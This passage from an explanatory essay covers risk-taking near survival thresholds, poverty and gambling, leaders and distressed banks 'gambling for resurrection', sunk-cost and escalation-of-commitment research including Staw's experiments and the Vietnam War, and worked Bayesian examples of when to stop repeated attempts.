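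Lim and colleagues defend the rule by noting that risk makes little difference far from the threshold. A team that expects to score 40, for example, could double its spread from 10 to 20 and still have only about a 0.1% chance of reaching 100. A bird that is almost sure to survive, or almost sure to die, also has little to gain from choosing correctly, so natural selection would have little effect on how it chooses. They add that the rule suits small birds better than larger animals, which can go without food for longer.

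This defence is reasonable, but it makes the rule harder to test, because an experiment that finds no preference counts against the rule only if the animals were near the threshold. Many animals also tend to stay with an option after a win and leave it after a loss, which is harder to explain away. Houston and Rosenström point out that an animal following the rule would never abandon the variable option after a bad result, because a bad result increases its need for luck.

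Houston and Rosenström also reject the idea that low reserves are enough to justify risk. An animal that has to survive a series of nights should care about more than surviving tonight, because starting tomorrow with almost no reserves is dangerous. It may also starve during the day if its reserves fall too low, so it has a reason to avoid a gamble even when it expects to fall short by dusk. Depriving a mouse of food therefore makes it hungry but doesn't necessarily put it in the position of the bird, which is certain to die if it feeds steadily and can survive only by luck.

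### Poverty and the desperation threshold

Economists and psychologists have long disagreed about whether poverty makes people avoid risk, because they can't afford to lose, or seek it, because they have little left to lose. The desperation-threshold model, which Benoît de Courson, Willem Frankenhuis and Daniel Nettle developed from the work on foraging, predicts both. In the model, people try to keep their resources above the level that covers their basic needs, so they should be cautious when they are just above it and willing to gamble when they are below it.

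The needs can be social as well as physical. *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?* (2023) uses a threshold of this kind to model violence and property crime, and includes needs such as respect. It also quotes the political scientist James Scott, who thought "danger zone" was a better description than a sharp level for the Asian farmers he studied.

In 2025 the model's developers tested it on people's choices about money in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*. They used a year of monthly surveys of 240 adults in the UK and 232 in France. Each survey offered seven hypothetical choices between a 50% chance of €800 and a certain sum ranging from €100 to €700. Someone €600 short of the rent should prefer the bet even to a certain €500, because only the €800 would cover the shortfall, whereas someone €400 short should take a certain €400.

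The researchers measured resources in two ways. The objective measure compared household income with unavoidable costs such as rent and energy. The subjective measure combined people's own estimates of their risk of becoming destitute, losing their home and losing their job. The table shows how often people made extreme choices. Anyone who accepted more than four bets had turned down a guaranteed sum larger than the bet's average payoff.

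| Survey responses | Accepted no bets | Accepted more than four bets |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17.4% | 6.0% |
| Lowest 5% on the objective measure | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Lowest 5% on the subjective measure | 23.7% | 12.0% |

On both measures, extreme caution was more common among the poorest people. Extreme risk-taking was clearly more common among them only on the subjective measure. On the other measure, the rise from 6.0% to 8.4% could easily be chance. Even among people who felt poorest, about twice as many refused every bet as accepted more than four.

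The evidence for a switch at a particular threshold is weaker. When the researchers fitted two straight lines to the subjective data, risk-taking fell as resources rose to a turning point near the bottom, then increased. Only 3.9% of responses lay below that point. A smooth curve did not fit the data statistically significantly better than a single straight line, and the researchers found no reliable rise in risk-taking among the poorest when they used the objective measure.

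The subjective measure may be better, because people know about savings and needs that the researchers didn't record. But it could also mislead, because someone who is panicking for another reason might both overestimate the risk of destitution and choose more bets, as de Courson and colleagues acknowledge. Habitual gambling could also cause poverty, although people's choices varied too much from month to month for a fixed taste for gambling to explain everything. The participants also weren't playing for real money.

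Other evidence supports the model more directly. De Courson and colleagues cite laboratory games in which players need a minimum number of points to be paid, and tend to take more risk when they are below it. They also cite a study by Akesaka and colleagues, which found that older Americans who relied heavily on social security were more willing to take risks shortly before a payment arrived. The games show that people can respond to a threshold set for them. The social security study comes closer to showing that such thresholds exist in ordinary life, because the same people changed their choices as their money ran out.

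### Leaders who are losing a war

In politics and banking, other people often bear the losses when an actor's gamble fails. Political scientists call it "gambling for resurrection" when a leader starts or prolongs a war hoping that a sudden success will save their position.

Suppose a leader can settle now, at a cost to the country of £40 billion, or fight on with a one-in-five chance of escaping without further cost and a four-in-five chance of losing £100 billion. Fighting on costs the country an average of £80 billion, so settling is better for the country. But if the leader would lose office after either a settlement or a defeat, fighting on offers the only chance of staying in office, at 20%. The leader can therefore rationally choose to fight on, even though this costs the country an average of £40 billion more than settling.

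Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analyse this as a principal-agent problem, in which someone acts on behalf of others who can't fully monitor them. Heads of state usually know much more than the public about a foreign intervention's prospects. If the public can't judge the decision, it may judge the result and remove any leader who loses. That gives leaders a reason to avoid reckless wars, but it also creates a threshold, and a leader who already expects to fall below it has little reason to stop fighting.

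In *War and Punishment*, Goemans (2000) argues that a leader's fate after losing office matters as well as the chance of losing it. On his account, democratic leaders tend to leave losing wars quickly to appease the public, and dictators do so to avoid being overthrown by internal enemies. Leaders of mixed regimes are the most likely to gamble. These regimes contain competing groups but shut much of the population out of power. Their leaders can face exile, prison or death after even a modest defeat, so a larger defeat adds little to their personal loss.

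Goemans supports this with statistics and case studies that include Germany, Britain and France. Comparing regimes is useful because it links the decision to fight on to what leaders stand to lose. But regimes also differ in other ways, including how much their leaders hear about military failures. A leader who continues a losing war may be misinformed, or may reasonably think the enemy's terms are worse than further fighting.

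Democratic leaders may take such gambles too. In Valenzuela Correa and Smith's model (*Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, 2025), they generally avoid international disputes but gamble for resurrection when their risk of removal rises. The model concerns starting disputes rather than ending wars, so it doesn't directly contradict Goemans, but it suggests that a leader's immediate prospects could matter as much as the type of regime.

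### Distressed banks

Bank owners can face a similar choice because they don't have to cover all of the bank's losses. Suppose a bank owes its depositors £100 million, which a public insurer guarantees, but its assets are worth only £95 million. If it closes now, the owners get nothing and the insurer pays £5 million. Suppose it can instead make an investment with a 20% chance of raising its assets to £120 million and an 80% chance of reducing them to £70 million. The investment loses £15 million on average, but the owners' expected payout rises from nothing to £4 million, while the insurer's expected cost rises from £5 million to £24 million.

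In *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (2019), Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz present evidence against the view, held by many banking researchers, that troubled banks behave like this. They quote a 2004 paper by Freixas, Rochet and Parigi that calls such gambling typical of banks in distress. Their evidence comes from 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, two periods that include financial crises and had different regulations. In a later version of the study, *Distressed Banks, Debt Overhang, and Regulation* (2019), they report that distressed banks raised new capital from shareholders, shrank their balance sheets, and cut branches and staff. Observable measures of the banks' riskiness also fell.

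The owners may still have an incentive to gamble, but other incentives may outweigh it. The 2020 version, *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?*, lists several. A bank's licence and customer relationships can be worth a lot if it survives, so its owners may have more to lose than the balance sheet shows. Managers, who make the decisions, may not share the owners' gains, and regulators can intervene.

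The finding concerns the average distressed bank, so a few could have gambled while most became more cautious. Banks could also have taken risks that the researchers' measures missed. And where risk fell, it could have been because managers chose caution or because regulators forced it on them.

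## Past spending and the need to justify it

Leaders who gamble for resurrection continue because of what another attempt might bring them. People also continue because of past spending and decisions. They may not want to waste the money or admit that they chose the wrong project. These motives can occur separately. A manager who takes over a half-finished bridge, for example, inherits the spending but has no decision of her own to defend.

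### Ski trips, theatre tickets and an aeroplane

The sunk-cost effect is a greater tendency to continue with something after putting money, effort or time into it. Arkes and Blumer tested for it in ten experiments, nine of which were questionnaires for students. In the first, 61 students imagined paying $100 for a ski weekend in Michigan and $50 for one in Wisconsin, then learning that both trips were on the same weekend. They couldn't return or resell either ticket. Although they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, 33 chose Michigan.

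In a later version of the question, 86 students imagined winning a free trip from a radio station. They could choose a trip to Michigan worth $100 or a trip to Wisconsin worth $50 that they expected to prefer. Although they had spent nothing, 44 of them (51%) chose Michigan, compared with 54% in the first experiment. Arkes and Blumer treat the comparison as a test of whether having one's own money at stake strengthens the effect. But it also suggests that many students in the first experiment chose Michigan because the higher price made the trip seem better, or because they disliked wasting something valuable, rather than because they had paid for it.

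The one experiment with real spending took place at a university theatre. Researchers randomly assigned the first 60 people who asked for a season ticket to pay the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. They left out six people who were buying as couples. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 for those who had paid $13 and 3.29 for those who had paid $8. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and the differences were no longer statistically significant.

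Because the discounts were assigned at random, all three groups should have been about equally keen on theatre. But the evidence is weak, because each group had fewer than 20 people and a $7 discount reduced attendance no more than a $2 discount did. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. With two-tailed tests, neither difference would have been significant at the usual 5% level.

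The largest effect came from a story about an airline developing a plane that radar can't detect. In the story, a rival has just started selling a similar plane that is faster and more economical. Some students decided whether to finish a project that was 90% complete, and others decided whether to start one.

| Version of the story | Already spent | Still to pay | Students who would build the plane |
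|---|---|---|---|
| You are the president, and the project is 90% complete | Most of $10 million | About $1 million | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| You are the president, and an employee proposes the project | Nothing | $1 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| The same proposal with a larger budget | Nothing | $10 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Acme Airline has a project that is 90% complete | Most of $10 million | $1 million | 37 of 58 (64%) |
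| An employee of Acme proposes the project | Nothing | $1 million | 2 of 37 (5%) |

Students were also more optimistic about a project that was under way, giving it a 41% chance of financial success on average, compared with 34% for a new proposal. So past spending may change what people believe as well as what they do, though Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism led to the decision to continue or followed from it.

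Arkes and Blumer's explanation is that people don't want to appear wasteful. In another of their questions, students imagined cooking two identical frozen dinners, one bought for $3 and one for $5, before a guest cancelled. They had to choose which to eat and which to throw away. Most had no preference, but 21 chose to eat the $5 dinner and two chose the $3 dinner.

The wish to avoid waste can also make people spend less. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine owning a printing company that had just spent $200,000. A bankrupt competitor then offered them a printing press for $10,000 that would work 50% faster than their own at about half the cost. The share who would buy it was 77% if the $200,000 had gone on delivery trucks but only 53% if it had gone on a new press of their own, apparently because buying another would make the earlier purchase look like a waste. People who are unwilling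 to write off past spending can therefore fail to switch to a better method, even when no one is asking them to spend more on the old one.

In *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, Zhu and Feldman (2025) repeated three studies that Arkes had published in 1996 and replicated the results of two. In one of those two, participants rated minimising waste as the most important reason for their choice, though people's stated reasons aren't always the real ones.

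### Using something and paying to finish it

A theatregoer with a season ticket can see another play without paying any more, whereas the airline has to spend another $1 million. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, argue that researchers have often confused these two kinds of decision. In a utilisation decision, people choose whether or how much to use something they have already paid for. In a progress decision, they choose whether to put more resources into a project that will bring its full benefits only when complete. Only progress decisions can involve escalation in the sense of spending more, so the theatre experiment is weak evidence about why organisations keep funding failing projects.

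Roth and colleagues combined results from studies published between 1976 and 2013. They report 98 effect sizes in the abstract but 100 in the text. The average effect was about 0.50 standard deviations, so a typical person with a sunk cost was more inclined to continue than about 69% of people without one. The average was 0.58 for utilisation decisions and 0.44 for progress decisions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Results varied widely between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case.

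The effect was stronger among students and young people, who were the subjects of much of the research. When people were deciding whether to use something they had already paid for, the effect faded with time, as it had in the theatre example. People seem to be less influenced by a payment the longer ago they made it.

Knowing some economics gave no significant protection. Arkes and Blumer had found the same when they gave the question about the two paid-for ski trips to 61 economics students who had studied sunk costs earlier that term. A third of them chose Michigan, about the same proportion as psychology students who had never taken economics. Experience of the particular decision may help more than general training. Roth and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Garland and others in which petroleum geologists judging whether to continue drilling showed no sunk-cost effect. But a geologist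 who has paid for four dry wells has also learned that the field may be dry, which is a good reason to stop.

Two studies with real choices found that past spending had little or no effect. Friedman and colleagues (2007) had people play a computer game in which they sailed between islands and dug for treasure. Most players decided rationally whether to keep digging on an island, and what they had paid to reach it had only a small and erratic effect. Ashraf and colleagues (2010) sold a water purification solution to households in Zambia. After a household agreed to a price, the sellers gave it a surprise discount of random size, so households that were equally willing to buy paid different amounts. Those that paid more did not use the solution more.

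*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) describes a more direct comparison by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, in which the same participants showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical stories and the opposite effect in an experiment that measured their behaviour. Stories may exaggerate the effect because a wrong answer has no consequences, or because they draw so much attention to the money already spent.

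However, the sunk cost effect doesn't always disappear when people make real choices. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work to earn a lottery, then offered to exchange it for a clearly better one. About 23% kept the lottery they had earned. The researchers attribute roughly a third of this to the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more because they own it. That leaves about 15% of participants whose choice the sunk effort might explain.

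Effort and time may also work differently from money. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) recount in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* that Soman found a weaker sunk cost effect for time than for money in 2001, and that encouraging people to account for their time as they would for money strengthened the effect. If so, a team that has lost a year on a failing method may find it easier to abandon the method than a team that has lost a year's budget, even when the losses are equally large.

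### Nearness to completion

In the story about the plane, the project with the large past investment is also almost finished. Someone who ignores the money already spent might therefore still prefer to complete it, because finishing costs about $1 million and produces a $10 million plane. The new proposals offer only a $1 million plane for $1 million or a $10 million plane for $10 million.

At the students' own estimate of a 41% chance of success, spending another $1 million is worthwhile if success would bring in more than about $2.4 million. At their estimate of 34%, starting a $10 million project would require about $29 million. Because the required returns differ so much, the gap between 85% and 17% in the table doesn't measure the sunk-cost effect alone. Some of the students may have reasoned badly, since the rival's plane was better and might leave no market for theirs, but the experiment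 can't show how many.

The same problem affects another 1990 study by Garland. Roth and colleagues report that it found people's willingness to continue rose steadily with the proportion of the budget already spent, but on most projects, a team that has spent 90% of its budget has also done most of the work.

An experiment has to vary money spent and work completed independently to separate their effects. Some participants might consider a project that has used 90% of its budget but completed only 10% of the work, and others a project that has used 10% of its budget and completed 90% of the work. When Conlon and Garland did something like this in 1993, people's willingness to continue depended mainly on how much of the work was complete, which researchers call the completion effect. This can be reasonable, because less remains to pay when a project is nearly done, but people may also want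 to finish for the sake of finishing.

An advocate can make a project harder to stop by getting it close to completion. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get new plants under construction before opponents noticed, reasoning that nobody sensible would abandon a $2.5 billion project. They present this as a way of exploiting people's irrationality, but the plan could also work against an opponent who ignores sunk costs, because a nearly finished plant, like the research team's apparatus, can be worth completing even if starting it was a mistake.

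Cost overruns make past spending an unreliable measure of how close a project is to completion. A project that has spent 90% of its original budget isn't 90% complete if it now needs twice that budget. Its supporters can say year after year that it is nearly finished, each time presenting the next payment as the last.

### Staw's investors

Sunk costs don't explain why it should matter who made the original decision. Students who imagined themselves as the airline's president were more willing to finish the plane than those who read about Acme (85% versus 64%), but they were also more willing to start a new one (17% versus 5%). Past spending therefore raised the share willing to invest by 69 percentage points in the first group and 58 in the second, a small difference for experiments of this size.

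Staw had tested responsibility more directly. Each of his business students played a financial executive at a company whose earnings were falling. The experiment had three steps:

1. The company put $10 million of development money into either its consumer products or its industrial products. Half the students chose between the two, and the other half read that a previous executive had chosen.
2. The students saw five years of results. For half of them, the chosen products had recovered while the others had declined. For the rest, it was the reverse.
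3. All the students divided another $20 million between the two kinds of product however they liked.

Staw measured how much of the $20 million went to the products that had received the first investment. The averages, to the nearest million, were as follows.

| Who made the first choice | The chosen products did badly | The chosen products did well |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $13 million | $9 million |
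| A previous executive | $9 million | $8 million |

Only the students who had made a choice that turned out badly gave it more than $10 million, which was half the money. Students who inherited the failing investment gave it about $4 million less, although they had the same possible reasons to fund it. The weaker products might need the money more or have more room to improve. Funding them isn't necessarily a mistake, because the story doesn't settle which investment would earn more.

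The experiment measured one decision after one piece of bad news, so it doesn't show what people do after repeated failures. Roth and colleagues describe a later experiment by Staw and Fox (1977) in which participants made several allocations over time. The amounts neither rose nor fell steadily. Participants invested less in the second decision than in the third, as if they had hesitated and then recommitted.

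Recent attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had mixed results. Białek and colleagues translated his story into Polish and analysed answers from 365 people. Participants gave more money to the chosen products after success than after failure, and who had made the first choice had no detectable effect. Participants don't seem to have answered carelessly, since only 11% split the money evenly.

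Białek and colleagues might have weakened the effect by leaving out a step in which Staw asked the students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it. They left it out because they thought it could affect the results in other ways, such as by improving people's memory of the information. If the need to defend a decision causes escalation, writing a defence could strengthen that need. But a bias that appears only after people have written a defence would be narrower than the one Staw described.

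Schultze and Schulz-Hardt also had mixed results in 2022 when they tried to replicate and extend Staw's work, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* found only partial support in 2025. Responsibility may well increase escalation in some settings, but Staw's original numbers probably overstate how reliably it does so.

### Why responsibility might matter

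Staw explained escalation as self-justification. People want to think of themselves as competent, and a failed decision threatens that belief. Stopping would confirm that the decision was wrong, while investing more leaves open the possibility that it will turn out right. If he is right, people who made the first decision should invest more after failure than people who inherited it, even when both have the same information.

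A simpler explanation is that the people who made the decision liked the project more to begin with. In Staw's experiment, a student who chose consumer products presumably thought they were the better investment. A student who read that someone else had chosen them might have preferred industrial products all along, and so would find it easier to abandon the first choice. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested this idea in 2009 by taking into account which option the people without responsibility would have chosen. Among people with the same initial preference, the effect of responsibility largely disappeared. People could therefore keep investing because a few bad results don't completely cancel their earlier opinion, which can be perfectly sensible, even if they have no need to protect their self-image.

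People may also continue because they see stopping as a certain loss and continuing as a chance to avoid it. According to prospect theory, this makes the risky choice attractive. Northcraft and Neale (1986), in *Opportunity Costs and the Framing of Resource Allocation Decisions*, argue that people see the decision this way because they forget what else they could do with the money. When the researchers made these alternatives more explicit, people's decisions came closer to an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Loss framing can explain why people who inherit a failing project also continue it. It can explain the effect of responsibility only if newcomers don't feel their predecessors' losses as their own.

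People in organisations may continue because they are afraid of losing their jobs. In *The Trapped Administrator* (Fox and Staw, 1979), participants played managers whose policy was doing badly. Those who had insecure jobs and also faced resistance to the policy were the most committed to it. Such managers can persist without deceiving themselves. If they would be dismissed for admitting failure, they have little to lose by continuing, like a leader who faces removal after either a settlement or a defeat.

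Reputation can matter even when no job is at risk. People may see someone who abandons a commitment as unreliable, and a manager who stops a project may lose the trust of colleagues who worked on it. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* tested some of these social influences in two preregistered experiments. In the first, people were more likely to persist after investing their own effort, even though stopping would not have wasted anything. In the second, they were more likely to persist when a partner had invested the effort, and when they believed the partner could see their decision. People have no need to justify someone else's effort, so self-justification can't be the whole explanation. But the researchers had not predicted the effect of being watched, and other experiments have found people equally likely to escalate in public and in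 private.

Most of these explanations predict that a new manager will be more willing to stop a project than the manager who started it, so the explanations are hard to tell apart in real organisations. Their predictions differ more about what would change the original manager's mind. If she fears dismissal, job security should make her more willing to stop. If she has misjudged the alternatives, better information about them should help, but it would make little difference to a manager who already knows the project is failing and fears the consequences of admitting it.

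Managers can regret abandoning a promising project as well as persisting with a failing one. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that these two mistakes had different effects on later escalation. A manager's response to a current failure may therefore depend on which mistake she remembers making.

### What holds up across studies

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), by Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles, statistically combined the results of earlier research to compare the causes of escalation. It grouped them into features of the project, the psychology of the decision maker, social pressures and the structure of the organisation. Sunk costs and personal responsibility were both associated with more escalation. That supports Staw's general claim better than any single experiment can, although combining studies doesn't remove faults they share.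 For instance, if journals were more willing to publish experiments that found escalation, the average effect would be too high.

The combined evidence also doesn't show that sunk costs and responsibility cause most of the escalation in real organisations. An experimenter can make a past investment the most prominent fact in a one-page story. In a company, sales forecasts, contracts, office politics and the prospect of promotion can also influence a manager's decision, and any of them might matter more than the past investment.

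Another review, *Putting Escalation of Commitment in Context* (Sleesman, Lennard, McNamara and Conlon, 2018), looked beyond individual decision makers to groups and organisations. Large projects rarely depend on one person's need to feel competent. A committee can continue a project because no member wants to be the first to object, or because the department that runs it also writes the progress reports. In most experiments, however, individuals still make decisions about hypothetical investments, so the evidence is weakest for the large public failures that people most often use as examples.

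### Vietnam as a disputed example

The title of Staw's paper, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, echoes a 1967 song by Pete Seeger about a captain who keeps ordering his soldiers deeper into a river. Listeners took the song as a protest against the Vietnam War, which has become a standard example of escalation of commitment. The United States increased its military personnel in South Vietnam from about 23,000 at the end of 1964 to more than 500,000 in 1968, but the communists still won in 1975.

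According to the self-justification reading, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers sent more troops partly because withdrawing would have meant admitting that the earlier deployments were a mistake. Each commitment made that admission harder. George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned Johnson in July 1965 that once American forces had suffered heavy casualties, the country could not stop short of its full objectives without humiliation. Arkes and Blumer write that some people opposed ending the war before total victory because they believed doing so would waste the lives already lost.

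Such arguments don't prove that sunk costs drove the decisions. Two senators defended the costly Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway by saying that stopping would waste the money already spent. Arkes and Blumer note that the senators may have had other motives and used this argument because they thought it would persuade people. A president who wants to continue a war for electoral reasons could also find it useful to talk about the soldiers who have died.

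Daniel Ellsberg, a former Defense Department analyst, offered a different explanation in his 1971 essay *The Quagmire Myth and the Stalemate Machine*. He had worked on the Pentagon Papers, the department's secret history of the Vietnam War, and later leaked them to the press. Ellsberg argued that presidents knew the measures they chose would probably not bring victory, but expected them to prevent defeat for the time being. He said they had usually learned this from advisers and intelligence reports. He was rejecting the view that presidents had stumbled into a quagmire through a series of small steps, each of which they believed would be enough to win.

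Ellsberg argued that presidents followed two rules. They must not lose South Vietnam to communism before the next election, and they should avoid drastic measures, such as sending large numbers of ground troops, unless the first rule required them. Together, the rules produced a stalemate. A president did just enough to postpone defeat when it looked close, and had no reason to do more once the danger passed. He escalated to avoid defeat while he was in office, whereas a leader gambling for resurrection hopes for a sudden victory.

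The two explanations differ on what presidents believed. Self-justification should make people too optimistic, like the students who gave the half-built plane a better chance than the new one. Ellsberg's explanation works even if presidents were privately pessimistic all along. Ball's memo supports Ellsberg, since it shows that Johnson received a clear warning before the largest increases. But Johnson may not have believed the warning, because other officials and generals told him that the war was going well.

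If presidents kept fighting in Vietnam mainly to defend their own decisions, one who inherited the war should have found it easier to leave. Against this, Ellsberg could point to a policy that had lasted through several presidencies, under both parties. Richard Nixon fits neither explanation perfectly. He began withdrawing troops in 1969, as someone who had not been responsible for sending them might, but he also extended the ground war into Cambodia and did not reach a peace agreement until 1973, after his re-election.

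Robert McNamara's conduct is harder to explain by self-justification. As defence secretary, he had done as much as almost anyone to expand the Vietnam War, so he had a great deal to justify. But by 1967 he was urging President Johnson to limit troop numbers and stop bombing North Vietnam.

Ellsberg's explanation also has a weakness. The size of the escalation can hardly count against it, because even half a million troops can be called "just enough" to avoid defeat if one decides afterwards how many were necessary. The best evidence for it is what advisers predicted before each decision, but their predictions differed. Both motives could also have operated at once, since a president who at first wanted to delay defeat could have come to believe in the war as spending and casualties grew.

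If Ellsberg was mostly right, teaching presidents to ignore sunk costs would have done little to shorten the war, because they were responding to the future punishment they expected from voters if they lost it.

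## When another attempt is justified

Whether another attempt is worth making depends largely on its chance of success, which the actor usually has to estimate from the failures so far. Depending on the task, those failures can make the next attempt seem less or more likely to succeed.

### When each failure is bad news

Suppose the research team is trying a new method and thinks there is a 50% chance that it can work. If it can, each attempt has a 20% chance of success, and if it can't, every attempt will fail. Success is worth £100,000 and an attempt costs £5,000.

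Let *b* be the probability the team gives to the project being feasible. A feasible project fails 80% of the time and an infeasible one always fails. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the team's belief after another failure should be

*b*′ = 0.8*b* / (0.8*b* + 1 − *b*)

The first failure lowers the belief from 50% to 44%. The fall is small because even a feasible project usually fails.

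The next attempt has a 0.2*b* chance of success, so it is worth making if

0.2*b* × £100,000 > £5,000, or *b* > 0.25

Below this cut-off, the team can't justify another attempt by hoping that later ones will be more promising, because another failure would only lower its belief further. The belief is 29% after four failures and 24.7% after five, so the team should make a fifth attempt and stop if it fails. Stopping at that point is a close decision, since a sixth attempt would lose only about £60 on average.

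At the start, this plan is worth about £12,700 to the team on average. But in about two-thirds of cases, the team will fail five times and lose £25,000. In about a quarter of those cases, the project was feasible, so a rival who carries on may succeed and make the team look as if it gave up too easily.

The right stopping point depends heavily on the team's initial belief. A team that was 90% confident at the start should stop after fifteen failures. An observer therefore can't call a team's tenth attempt irrational without knowing what evidence the team had at the start. The value of success matters less. If success were worth £200,000, the team that started at 50% should stop after nine failures instead of five.

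### When each failure brings success closer

Now suppose the team is repairing an instrument that has between one and ten faults, with each number equally likely. Each attempt costs £5,000, repairs one fault and ends with a test, which the instrument passes only if no faults remain. After seven failed tests, the instrument must have started with eight, nine or ten faults, so the next attempt has a one-in-three chance of success.

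| Failures so far | Chance that the next attempt succeeds: new method | Chance that the next attempt succeeds: faulty instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 5.8% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 20.0% |
| 7 | 3.5% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 2.4% | 100% |

Both projects start with a 10% chance of success, and an attempt at either is justified only if the chance is at least 5%. After seven failures, the team should already have abandoned the new method but should keep trying to repair the instrument.

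Judging each repair separately can be too strict, because a failed repair still leaves the team closer to success. If each repair cost £15,000, the first would have a 10% chance of producing £100,000, so on its own it would lose £5,000 on average. But the whole job would take 5.5 repairs on average and cost £82,500, so it would still be worth starting.

A team may not know which of these situations it is in. If it initially considers them equally likely, then after seven failures the next attempt has about a 13% chance of success, so it should continue. After ten failures it can rule out that it is steadily repairing an instrument with at most ten faults, so it should stop.

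That conclusion depends on knowing the maximum number of faults. *Visions and Mirages*, an online forum post, describes a project in which every step reveals another that no one expected. The remaining work never looks greater than before, so continuing always seems reasonable, even after the actor has put in twice the effort they would originally have accepted and is no closer to finishing. By then, the actor should start to doubt the estimates of what remains. A team that expected at most ten faults and has found twelve has good reason to distrust its claim that only two are left.

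In *Too Close to Quit*, Garland and Conlon (1998) again found the completion effect, but not the usual sunk-cost effect, among experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. Responding to how much work is complete makes sense for someone repairing the instrument, but not for a team that keeps finding new faults.

### Why past spending can be worth knowing

These examples help explain an argument against the usual advice to ignore sunk costs. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that letting past spending influence a decision is often rational, because that spending can carry information, affect reputation or reflect limits on money and time.

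Past spending is informative when it is related to the chance of success. If the team has spent £35,000 on seven repairs, the instrument is probably nearly ready. If it has spent the same amount on seven failed attempts with the new method, that suggests the method doesn't work. A team that follows a rule to ignore past spending could ignore this evidence too.

Past spending can justify another attempt if it leaves an actor with too little money to switch to a better method. A team that has spent £25,000 of its £30,000 on one method can no longer switch to a better one that costs £20,000, so it may be right to spend the last £5,000 on the old method. The same applies to someone who has spent ten years training for one career and has too few working years left to train for another.

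Past spending can also help people who have forgotten why they started. *Mnemonomics* (Baliga and Ely, 2011) proposes that people with imperfect memories use a large initial investment as a sign that they once had good reasons to expect a large return. The paper's experiment gave this idea some support. Past spending can still mislead someone whose original reasons were bad, or who has since learned something that outweighs them.

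All of this is consistent with the view that sunk costs should not affect decisions. In each case, past spending matters because of present facts, such as the team's bank balance or the probable state of the instrument. Once the team knows those facts, the amount it has spent is irrelevant. McAfee and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest as a warning to observers, who often know how much an actor has spent but not what the actor has learned.

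### Repeated failure in grants, start-ups and terrorism

Outside these simple examples, people change their approach between attempts. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used three large sets of records to study what distinguishes people who eventually succeed from those who don't.

| Field | Records | What counted as success |
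|---|---|---|
| Grants from the US National Institutes of Health | 776,721 applications by 139,091 researchers, 1985–2015 | Winning the grant |
| Start-ups backed by venture capital | 58,111 companies involving 253,579 people, 1970–2016 | A stock-market listing or a high-value merger or sale within five years of the first investment |
| Terrorist attacks | 170,350 attacks by 3,178 organisations, 1970–2017 | Killing at least one person |

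For grants and attacks, the last failure before a success was better than the first, which would not be expected if success were a matter of luck. Start-ups showed the same difference, but it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. But long runs of failure were more common than expected, which suggests that not everyone learned steadily from failure.

Yin and colleagues explain this with a model in which each attempt has many components. A grant application, for example, includes a budget and preliminary data. For each component, the actor either creates a new version of random quality or reuses the best version from the last *k* attempts. If that version has quality *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that the actor replaces it is (1 − *x*)^α. Actors therefore tend to keep good components and replace bad ones, and a higher α makes them keep more.

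The actor forgets a good version after replacing it *k* times in a row. If *k* is below a critical point of 1/α, actors forget good versions so often that quality improves a little and then levels off. Above the critical point, they keep improving and need less and less time for each new attempt. If α is 0.4, the critical point is 2.5, so an actor who draws on the last two attempts will stagnate, one who draws on three will keep improving, and one who draws on four will improve as fast as someone who remembers every attempt. Small differences in how people use their earlier work can therefore lead to very different results.

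To test the model, Yin and colleagues compared actors who eventually succeeded with those who had failed and then made no further attempt for at least five years. The groups had similar numbers of failures and performed about equally well on their first attempts, but they had begun to differ by the second failure. The time between attempts shrank only in the group that later succeeded. Only that group's performance improved between the first and second attempts, although for grants the improvement was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

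These findings suggest that the number of failures is a poor guide to whether someone should continue, and that whether their attempts are improving is a better one. In the model, people who stagnate don't work less than others, but they may waste effort by replacing parts that were already good.

But the records don't show which components people reused, so they can't establish that reusing earlier work caused success. A researcher with more staff could both reapply sooner and produce a better application. A better score on the second attempt could also mean that the underlying idea was good, regardless of what the researcher had learned. And some people may have slowed down because they were working on something else. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the pattern because the same pattern appears in three very different fields, but people in all three could have had other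 work. A funder could reasonably treat shorter gaps between attempts as a promising sign, but applicants wouldn't necessarily do better by rushing.

### More effort, a fresh approach or stopping

A team whose attempts have stopped improving can work harder, start again with a different approach or give up. *Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026) models this choice mathematically. A firm hires someone to bring a project to a target. Effort raises progress on average, but progress also rises and falls at random. The firm receives a large benefit if the project reaches the target and a smaller salvage value if it abandons the project.

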